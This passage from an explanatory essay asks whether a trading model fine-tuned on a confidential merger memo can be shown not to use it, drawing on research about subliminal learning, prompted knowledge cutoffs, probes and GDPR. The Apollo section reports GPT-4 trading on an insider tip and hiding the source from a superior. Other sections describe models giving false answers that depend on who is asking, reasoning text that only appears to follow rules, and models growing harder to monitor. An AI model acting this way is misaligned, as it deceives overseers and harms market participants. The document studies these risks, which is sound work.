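Other models do describe what they have learned. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions models that were trained on insecure code and then produced the statement "The code I write is insecure". According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a very small change to a model's weights can be enough to produce this kind of self-description. If the output of the firm's model gives a merger as the reason for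 favouring A, the firm should take that seriously and check it. The firm learns little if the output denies any knowledge of a merger.

The closest parallel from trading concerns public information. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a $765 million government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

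The researchers separately asked the model to rate news headlines and compared the ratings with the next day's returns. A rating one step more favourable was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. This association was about a third stronger when the model's recall of the company and date was one standard deviation higher. The headline did not contain the next day's price, and the rating was a single word such as "positive", so the memory was not visible in either.

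Dramatic news gets more coverage, which makes it easier to remember, but it may also be easier to interpret without any memory of what followed. Gao and colleagues cannot fully rule out this explanation for the extra accuracy. It disappeared for 2024, after the model's training data ended, but by then the model recalled almost nothing about any company, which left little variation to test. Models with different cutoff dates allow a more direct comparison. Besides their own models, Yan and colleagues tested another family with 4 billion weights, whose ratings earned 29.6 basis points when trained without later text and 32.7 when trained with it.

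So the firm's model could plausibly favour A without being able to state the merger. The evidence is weaker for the memo than for Kodak, because newspapers reported Kodak's rise many times, while the memo is one document about something that has not happened yet. The firm can adapt the test by asking its model and the twin whether A's shares will rise, with no news in the prompt. If only its own model leans towards predicting a rise, the memo is probably the cause. If neither does, the memo might still affect how its model interprets news.

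### Lessons broader than their examples

A model can also learn more from its examples than the developer intended. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 published the data it used, so the researchers could search it for the source of odd behaviour.

Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, although the phone came out in 2021 and the model is built on Llama 3.1, whose knowledge runs to December 2023. A keyword search of the training data found several examples in which the assistant declined to give technical details of the phone. Ai2's data should have taught the model to refuse requests for confidential information, not questions about the iPhone 13. Murray and colleagues did not report how often the model refused or retrain it without those examples, so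 the examples are a likely but unproven cause.

About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples corrected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When researchers trained models with fewer of these corrections, or added examples that accepted true claims, the models wrongly denied true claims less often and still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false ones.

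A small share of the data can cause such mistakes. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples were about its own identity, yet it sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects that the training data never mentioned. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. The model also moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. Putting five of the examples in the prompt instead shifted the model in the same direction but less far. Its accuracy on a mathematics test barely changed, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed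 the shift.

The change was only partly ideological. The right-leaning model's score for extreme right-wing statements rose from 0.09 to 0.28, but its score for extreme left-wing statements also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model less cautious in general.

The investment firm's memo could therefore affect advice about companies it never mentions. Suppose the folder holds several secret memos about takeovers of mid-sized chemical companies. The model might learn to favour such companies in general and recommend company B, which appears in none of the memos. That recommendation would carry causal taint, but the firm would find nothing by searching the folder for B's name. Blocking recommendations of A wouldn't help either. The firm would have to compare its model with the twin across many companies.

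The folder might also contain emails in which compliance staff refuse to discuss A. If the model learned to refuse all questions about A while answering questions about A's competitors, an alert trader could guess that something was happening at A.

Gentler training may not solve the problem. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examined how behaviour such as giving unsafe advice spreads from one subject to another when developers fine-tune all of a model's weights. The amount of spread tracked the amount of intended learning in nearly the same way across model families, sizes and common training settings. Changing the settings generally reduced the spread only if the model also learned less of what the developers wanted.

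### Traits that pass from one model to another

Graham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 write their training answers, partly because it comes from a different family than the models they fine-tuned. This lowered the risk of subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named and reported in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls.

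*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated this with a preference for cats. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose "cat" in 3.1 per cent of its answers. A student trained on number lists from the biased teacher chose it in 91.1 per cent, while a control student trained on lists from an unbiased teacher chose it in 2.9 per cent. The control is necessary because fine-tuning can change a model's preferences even when the teacher has none to pass on, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found.

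Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. For an unrelated input with a single number as output, let J list how strongly that output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·δ. With η for the step size, a training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by:

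Δθ = η (J·δ) J

Multiplying this change by δ, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives:

Δθ · δ = η (J·δ)² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so a small step of imitation cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's overall.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Its rating of company A equals a, and its output in a number task equals a + b. Training on the memo raises a to 3 and b to 1, so the teacher's output in the number task is 4. A student that starts from the same initial weights and learns to match this output changes both weights equally, ending with a = 2 and b = 2. It gains two thirds of the teacher's preference for A without training on any question about A. In a student with a different starting point, the number task might depend on other weights and leave a unchanged.

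The theory does not guarantee that every answer the student gives moves in the same direction as the teacher's. If the memo had changed a to −1 and b to 5, the number task would still give 4 and the student would still end with a = 2, so it would rate A higher even though the teacher had come to rate it lower. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a related result from experiments with favourite colours, in which students sometimes gained more preference for a similar colour than for the teacher's own. A teacher's preference for company A might likewise appear in the student as a preference for one of A's competitors.

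### When transfer fails

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not transfer between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) got the same result with a skill. They taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A student from a different model, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

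A shared starting point is not strictly necessary, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how many students preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
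|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models did occur, but it was usually weak. Using the same model as teacher and student no longer gave an advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the tokens it chose. But those probabilities included some for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed the names, almost nothing passed from a small model to a larger one in the same family.

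Some preferences fail to transfer even between copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that student models did not acquire a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Steering vectors also failed to produce these preferences in the original model.

### A second model trained on the firm's outputs

Suppose the investment firm sells its model's daily market commentary, and another company trains its own model on it. If the commentary praises A, the second model can learn to favour A from that praise. The case is harder if the firm has removed every passage about A.

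Dubiński and colleagues tested a conditional behaviour, similar to a preference that appears only when one company comes up. They trained a teacher model to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. Student models learned from the teacher's probabilities on number lists that contained no names and no French. They answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and never on the others. A student trained only on the numbers the teacher chose needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and its rate of French answers to prompts with female names peaked at 17 per cent.

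The second model could therefore inherit a preference for A, most plausibly if both companies started from the same base model and the firm also supplied its model's probabilities. Ordinary commentary might pass the preference to a wider range of models than number lists do, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is possible when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

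The second model would then carry causal taint even though nobody had trained it on the memo. A search of its training data would find no MNPI, and influence functions could at most point to harmless commentary. To measure the effect, the companies would need two twins. The firm's twin would write its own commentary, and the second twin, a copy of the second company's base model, would train on that. Leaving out the commentary would not work as a comparison, because it would also remove everything legitimate that the second model had learned from it.

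It might also be possible to find the preference in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identified the inherited trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, even for traits that did not show in images generated with the student's help. The researchers looked for traits such as a favourite animal, which is easier than looking for an unknown company.

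It is much less certain that the second model could learn the merger price. A student that comes to prefer owls already knows what owls are, but the price would be new information. Dubiński and colleagues came closest to testing this. They used a randomly generated calculation that turned four numbers into four others, so no earlier training data could have contained it. Their teacher scored 0.92 on the calculation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. It then produced 260,000 texts without digits.

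A student trained on the teacher's probabilities in these texts scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula fitted directly to examples of the calculation. A student trained only on the texts learned to answer with four numbers but scored zero. New information can therefore pass between models, but in this case the transfer was incomplete and required more than the teacher's text.

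None of these experiments trained a teacher on a single confidential document and then tested whether its student had learned the contents. Researchers could run this test safely by writing merger memos about invented companies and training the teacher on a random half of them. They would then check whether a student trained only on unrelated text preferred the companies in that half, and separately whether it could name the buyers and prices.

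## Telling a model not to use what it knows

The investment firm might add a line to the trading model's prompt telling it to ignore any confidential information about the companies in the news. Researchers call this approach simulated ignorance, because the model has to answer as if it had never learned that information.

If the prompt tells the model to ignore the memo about company A's merger, the prompt itself contains confidential information, and everyone who reads it learns of the merger. A general instruction to ignore confidential information avoids this, but the model must then work out which of the things it learned were confidential. Most research uses a simpler rule, a prompted cutoff, which tells the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) suggests that even prompted cutoffs can fail, partly because some training text carries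 no date.

If the instruction works, the firm's model should recommend A exactly as often as the twin does when both prompts include the instruction. Both prompts need it because a warning about confidential information might make any model more cautious.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested prompted cutoffs on nine models, using yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus. About 200 questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers in training. About 275 were settled after the latest cutoff, so no model should have known the answers. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date earlier than any of the outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast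 both sets equally well.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

B = (p − y)²

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 0.67 that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. None did, so its score was (0.67 − 0)² = 0.45. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The same model gave a probability of 1.00 that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and scored a perfect 0. Its written reasoning cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, which it should have ignored.

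Without the instruction, the models did much better on events they had learned about than on other events. The instruction closed 48 per cent of that gap. The trading model recommends A with probability 0.60, and its twin does so with probability 0.05. If the instruction closed the same share of this difference, the trading model would still recommend A with probability 0.34. This is only an illustration, because the 48 per cent refers to a gap in Brier scores, not in probabilities.

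The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models are worse at suppressing events that received heavy news coverage. The firm's model might therefore suppress the memo more easily, since no newspaper has written about it. But the firm fine-tuned its model on the memo, perhaps several times, and Li and colleagues did not test facts learned this way.

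### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap would mean little if the second set of questions were harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past most or all of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also got sharply worse at its own cutoff.

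The researchers also looked at human forecasters on Metaculus, using only predictions from the first two weeks of each question. The forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so the two sets were about equally hard for them.

In the human comparison, people forecast each question soon after it opened, while a model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would be forecasting from the start of 2023. The earlier questions were settled by spring 2024, but the later ones were settled in 2025, at least two years after that starting point. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from models that obeyed the instruction. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 avoids this problem because both answered the same questions, but it covers only two models, which differ in more than their training dates.

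The paper also gives two totals for the number of questions, 477 and 470, and two cutoffs for DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2024 and January 2025. If the true cutoff is early December, some of the late-2024 questions came after it. The paper cites a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon before 1 January 2025 as an event that no model could have known about, yet it lists a cutoff of January 2025 for the Gemini model that forecast it. These inconsistencies make the figure of 52 per cent uncertain, but they do not explain why a model with a later cutoff did so much better on the same questions.

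### Knowledge that matters only indirectly

The firm's traders will ask the model whether to buy A, not whether there is a merger. The memo matters to the answer only because a merger would raise the price. Prompted cutoffs work worst on questions like this, where the forbidden information affects the answer indirectly.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested whether DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o could follow an instruction to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The instruction worked 82.5 per cent of the time when the question asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who was president. It worked 70 per cent of the time for words with new meanings, such as "TikTok", which a model with a cutoff around 2010 should take to mean the sound of a clock. It worked only 19.2 per cent of the time for events that had changed because of something the question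 did not mention. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, as planned, because it should not know that the pandemic delayed them to 2021.

Models trained to reason at length did much better on the third set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50 per cent, compared with less than 21 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues instead found that reasoning models left larger gaps. The two results may be compatible because the tests measure different things. A model can correctly answer 2020, as someone in 2018 would, by recalling that the Olympics were postponed and then undoing the postponement, which still uses the forbidden knowledge. Forecast probabilities can reveal a smaller influence from such knowledge, because even a slight shift towards the true outcome improves the Brier score.

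Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the instructions by making the model write a short statement before its answer. In one version the model restates its cutoff, and in another it gives relevant facts with their years. They tested both on the same three sets of questions, but kept only the facts and events that every model knew when given no cutoff. On the indirect questions, using both raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1 per cent, perhaps because the extra text brought up the later events.

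Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The two statements raised the average success rate from 72.0 to 89.5 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning helped this time, with a rate of 82.2 per cent, so its effect depends on the kind of question. They warn that although their method reduces leakage, it "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

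### Look-ahead bias in financial forecasts

Finance researchers have a practical reason to want these instructions to work, because look-ahead bias inflates the results of backtesting (testing a trading strategy on past data). *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) reports that backtested returns often collapse once trading moves beyond the period covered by the model's training data.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter had exceeded 2.5 per cent. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent of the time for later quarters in its training data. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40 per cent of the time. That last period covered only about five quarters, so 40 per cent probably means two correct answers. The 98.0 per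 cent is better evidence that the model used what it was told to ignore, because no forecaster predicts economic growth that accurately.

They also argue that nobody can tell from a model's answers alone whether such an instruction worked. A correct forecast may come from good reasoning or from remembering the outcome, and a bad one may come from setting the outcome aside or from imitating a less informed forecaster. The researchers want to know how the model would have answered if the same training procedure had used only the earlier data, which a twin would show. Li and colleagues can estimate the average leakage across many questions if the two sets are equally hard, but they cannot show how an uninformed model would have answered any one question. The firm needs to know this about its purchase of A.

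Some forecasters remove names and dates from the text instead of telling the model not to use what it knows. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of the furniture company Ethan Allen discussing its earnings, with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model still identified the company, the quarter and the year. For similar transcripts from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, it named the company every time. The model may also recognise company A from the news if the firm calls it "Company X" in the prompt.

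*MemTrial* (2026) found a similar problem with hiding dates. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini divided money among types of investment with the dates hidden. Before its training cutoff, it beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month, but afterwards it did worse by 0.10 points. Memory is a plausible cause, but *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of such backtests, points out that market conditions also change between the two periods, so a drop in performance after the cutoff does not by itself prove memorization.

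Changing the date is a more direct test than hiding it. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave several models the same economic statistics, once with the real date and once with a false one. For 15 November 2008, during the financial crisis, every model forecast lower values with the real date. Since only the date differed, the models must have used something they learned in training. That need not have been knowledge of later events, because newspapers were already reporting the crisis that week.

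The firm could adapt this test by giving its model the same prices and news but replacing A's name with an invented one. If the model recommends A but not the invented company, it is drawing on something it learned about A. The source may be the memo or years of public reports, and the firm would need the twin to tell which.

Researchers can avoid look-ahead bias altogether by using date-limited models, such as those of Yan and colleagues, or by waiting. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects forecasts before the official figures come out, so no model can have been trained on them. Waiting does not help the firm, because the memo describes an event that has not happened yet. Its model could pass every date-based test and still succeed on A only because of the memo.

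### Subtracting the memory

A developer with access to the model's probabilities can try to correct them directly. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) proposes a method called FinCAD, which runs the model on two prompts. The first contains the news. The second is designed to bring out whatever the model remembers about later events. FinCAD then subtracts part of the second result from the first. In simplified form, with s for the score the model gives to an answer and α for the strength of the correction:

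corrected s = s(news) − α × s(memory)

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that the trading model recommends A. The score is 2.0 with the news, which means a probability of 0.88, and 1.5 with the prompt that brings out the memory. If α is 0.8, the corrected score is 2.0 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.8, and the probability falls to 0.69.

Whether 0.69 is the right answer depends on α. If α is too small, some of the memo's effect remains, and if it is too large, the memo causes the model to recommend A less often than the twin would. An instruction can overcorrect in the same way if it makes the model avoid every company it has confidential information about. The firm would then stay out of A because of information it was not supposed to use.

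FinCAD also needs a prompt that makes the model recall what it memorized, and the firm may not know what to ask for. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* adds that FinCAD sets the strength of its correction partly with data from after the model's cutoff, and that FinCAD's developers did not test a version with the strength fixed beforehand.

### The Apollo demonstration

Apollo Research gave GPT-4 the merger tip in its trading demonstration, which Fortune (2023) reported that November. Shkolnikov (2026) writes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that GPT-4 traded on the tip and then hid the source from a fictional superior, although the prompt did not tell it to lie. The frequency of such trades changed substantially when the experimenters varied the instructions, from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging this kind of trade.

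The demonstration is dated. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may have trained on descriptions of the scenario, which has been public since 2023. The tip was also in the prompt, not the training data, so the experimenters could delete it and run the model again to see what it would have done without the tip. The firm cannot so easily remove the memo from its model's weights to make the same comparison.

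Shkolnikov repeated the scenario with two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, again with the tip in the prompt. After the trade, Shkolnikov asked whether non-public information had arrived before the announcement, and measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer instead of counting lies. The preference for the false answer was stronger when the fictional superior did not already know about the tip than when the superior did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on how the question was phrased. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive wording and only 8 with negative wording.

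If a compliance officer asks the trading model whether it used the memo, its answer may also depend on how the question is worded and what the prompt implies about who is asking.

Another of Shkolnikov's experiments shows that a model can also report something that never happened. The model had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made different choices. Yet when it was later asked for the choice, its answers were spread across the ten options. When an earlier line had fixed the choice as number 8, the models gave that number about 99.9 per cent of the probability. A model's account of why it recommended A is also text it produces after the recommendation, and it may not describe what caused the recommendation.

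### Whether written reasoning can show non-use

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a decision, so the firm might keep this text and offer it as evidence that the model considered only prices and news.

Li and colleagues tested this kind of evidence by using GPT-4o to search the models' written reasoning for references to events after the prompted cutoff. People who checked a sample of 36 texts agreed with GPT-4o 94 per cent of the time. More than 98 per cent of the texts contained no such reference, but the models still did better on events they had learned about.

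The three reasoning models in the study had a larger gap than the other six, both when prompted for a direct answer (0.086 compared with 0.064) and when prompted for written reasoning (0.097 compared with 0.067). Slightly more of their text was free of forbidden references (98.8 per cent compared with 98.2 per cent), and it contained fewer logical errors. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards these models both for correct answers and for text that appears to follow the rules, but they did not test this.

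Some failures are easy to see in the model's reasoning. Asai and colleagues reproduce an example in which a model was asked whether El Salvador had made Bitcoin legal tender, but was forbidden to use knowledge from 2021 onwards. Its reasoning began with the vote of 9 June 2021 that made Bitcoin legal tender, followed by a statement that the model had no information about events after 2020. The final answer was "No", which the test would count as a success because it was the expected answer.

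Other failures don't show in the model's written reasoning. In *Fake Date Tests*, Kimi-K2 openly mentioned events after the cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanation seemed to use only information from before the cutoff, and the researchers came to doubt it only when they compared its forecasts for the real and false dates. So if a model's written reasoning mentions only public news, the firm still can't tell much about whether the memo influenced the model.

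Evidence from a model's written reasoning may become weaker. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems could become harder to audit and investigate. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when a prompt tells them to. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. Deciding whether to buy a share takes few steps, so a capable model may not need to write any of them down.

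### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. Shkolnikov cites work by Burns and colleagues, who recovered knowledge from these numbers without relying on the model's written answers. The firm could train a small program, called a probe, to detect the patterns in these numbers that usually accompany text about takeovers, then run the probe while the trading model processes ordinary news about A.

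If the probe responds to A but not to similar companies, the model may be linking A with a takeover. Running the same comparison on the twin would show whether public news explains the link. But even a link that came from the memo might not have affected the recommendation. To test whether it did, the firm would have to suppress the activity the probe detects and see whether the model still recommends A. The result would be stronger evidence of a causal effect than the probe alone.

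Showing that the model did not use the memo is harder. A probe detects only the pattern its developers trained it to find. The experiments with steering vectors suggested that training on the memo might only push the model towards favouring A, in which case a probe for takeovers would miss the effect.

Better tools for inspecting a model's internal activity may help. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, reported progress on methods for translating this activity into text and said the company already used them in monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that the methods were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A firm could use such tools to look for signs of the memo, but finding none would not prove that the memo had no effect.

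### People who are told to disregard something

People also find it hard to set aside what they know. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants an account of a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also read how it had supposedly ended, and they rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff told them to answer as if they did not know it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It closely resembles what Li and colleagues found in models, and it is the reason they used only early predictions from human forecasters.

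Courts nevertheless rely on such instructions. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge often tells them to disregard it. Nancy Steblay and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of this practice in 2006 and found that the evidence still influenced verdicts. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

Whether people can ignore forbidden information seems to depend on why it is forbidden. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors read about a murder trial in which a wiretap had recorded a confession. When the judge excluded the recording because it was barely audible, the jurors largely ignored it. When he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally, which gave them no reason to doubt it, they still tended to convict.

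The memo is the second kind of evidence, since it is accurate and the objection to it is a legal one. Researchers could run the same experiment on models by training them on invented memos. They would tell some models to ignore a memo because it was wrong and others to ignore it because it was confidential, then compare each group with models that were never trained on it.

In Li and colleagues' study, instructing a model not to use what it knows removed about half of the advantage, and nearly all of it on business questions. The Second Circuit's claim in *Teicher* that material information cannot lie idle in the human brain is therefore too strong for models. This is still a poor defence for the firm, because the average does not show whether the instruction worked for A.

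Psychologists can measure the effect on jurors only by comparing groups, because they can't repeat a trial with the same juror and leave out the confession. The firm can run the same prompt on its model with and without the instruction, and on the twin. A judge who doubts that jurors can ignore what they heard may declare a mistrial and start again with a new jury. Similarly, the firm could retire the model and trade with the twin.

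## Whether unlawful training makes later use unlawful

If the firm doesn't switch to the twin, it will keep using a model it should not have trained on the memo. Whether each new use is also unlawful depends on whether the legal taint passes from the training to the finished model, and causal taint does not determine that. Suppose the memo taught the model to favour mid-sized chemical companies. After the merger becomes public, that preference still carries causal taint, but insider trading law no longer restricts the information behind it. Now suppose somebody stole the memo, and the model and its twin both recommend company A with probability 0.60. The memo has not changed the advice, but a court might still order the firm to delete a model built partly from stolen data.

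### Three scenarios in European data protection law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data (information about an identifiable person). In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered what happens when a developer trains a model on personal data without a legal basis, and distinguished three scenarios.

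In one scenario, the same company trains and runs the model, and personal data remain in the weights. Regulators must then decide case by case whether the lack of a legal basis for training also makes running the model unlawful, partly by asking whether the two stages serve separate purposes. Many companies rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people whose data they use. The earlier breach counts against the company when it weighs these interests, for instance because people may not expect anyone to keep using unlawfully processed data.

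If a company acquires an unlawfully trained model from another company and runs it, the buyer has its own duty to process data lawfully, so regulators should ask whether it made appropriate checks. Those checks should cover where the data came from, whether they leaked in a security breach, and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. The EDPB expects more thorough checks where the risks to people are greater. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but a buyer cannot treat that declaration as conclusive. A buyer that never asked about the training data is therefore in a weaker position than one that asked and received false answers.

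In the last scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. If users type in new personal data, the GDPR covers those data, but the unlawful training does not make processing them unlawful. Regulators can still penalise the developer for the unlawful training.

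### Why extraction decides the third scenario

Under the EDPB's opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant: that someone could extract personal data from it, and that ordinary questions could reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that somebody is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB adds that a developer cannot escape the GDPR merely by claiming that its model is anonymous.

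The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data. If nobody can recover the personal data a model was trained on from its weights, running the model no longer processes those data. Two developers can therefore commit the same breach with the same records, but only the one whose model can reveal those records has a continuing legal problem when the model is used.

The other developer may still benefit from the breach. Suppose a bank unlawfully trains a model on 100,000 customers' account records. The finished model reveals nothing about any customer, but it predicts missed loan payments better than its twin. Its predictions carry causal taint from the records, but the GDPR lets the bank keep using them. The same gap appears with the merger memo, which contains bankers' names, which are personal data, and the price of company A, which is not. If nobody can extract the names from the model,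 the GDPR no longer applies to its use, even if the price still leads it to recommend A.

The rule therefore resembles a possession standard, because it depends on what the weights retain rather than on what influences the answers. It also has the weaknesses of extraction tests, which can miss text that longer prompts or further training would bring out. A developer that tries only short prompts may wrongly conclude that its model is anonymous. Regulators could also accept a model and later learn, through a better extraction method, that it still holds personal data.

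### What regulators can order

Under the opinion, a regulator that finds a breach can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is not possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate to the gravity of the breach, the risk to people, the amount of data, and the technical difficulty and cost. Regulators may also consider whether the company could retrain the model instead.

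The investment firm would have trouble arguing that the remedy was excessive, because repeating a short fine-tuning run without the memo would cost little. A developer that spent months on pre-training would have a stronger argument, even if the breach were the same. National law can also be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules. A developer could still argue that this provision doesn't apply to an anonymous model, because the model contains no such data.

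Ireland's regulator, which had asked for the opinion, opened an inquiry in April 2025 into whether the social network X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. X had already agreed in 2024 to stop using some of those posts. Such an agreement limits future training but does not by itself determine what should happen to models already trained on them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. One change would state expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI models. That could make unlawful training less common, but the three scenarios would still apply where it occurred.

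Another proposed change would require developers to remove sensitive data, such as health records, that they find in a dataset or model despite precautions to keep them out. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to prevent the model from using the data to produce outputs and prevent their disclosure. The duty to keep data out of the outputs is much closer to a use standard than the anonymity test is. To show compliance, a developer would need evidence that the data no longer influenced the outputs, and showing that attempts to extract the data from the model had failed would not be enough.

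### ROSS and answers that contained no copied text

An American copyright case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, closely parallels the trading model. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Nobody disputed that ROSS's answers were free of the copied text. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described how ROSS used the headnotes.

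A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, each labelled by how well it answered the question. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the passage they labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. ROSS's program learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. When a lawyer typed in a question, the program returned only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy.

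In February 2025, the federal trial court in Delaware found it undisputed that ROSS's answers contained no headnotes. The judge compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with ROSS's training questions and found that ROSS had copied 2,243 of them so obviously that no reasonable jury could disagree. This evidence came from the training files, and Thomson Reuters did not have to show that the headnotes were in the weights or had changed any search result.

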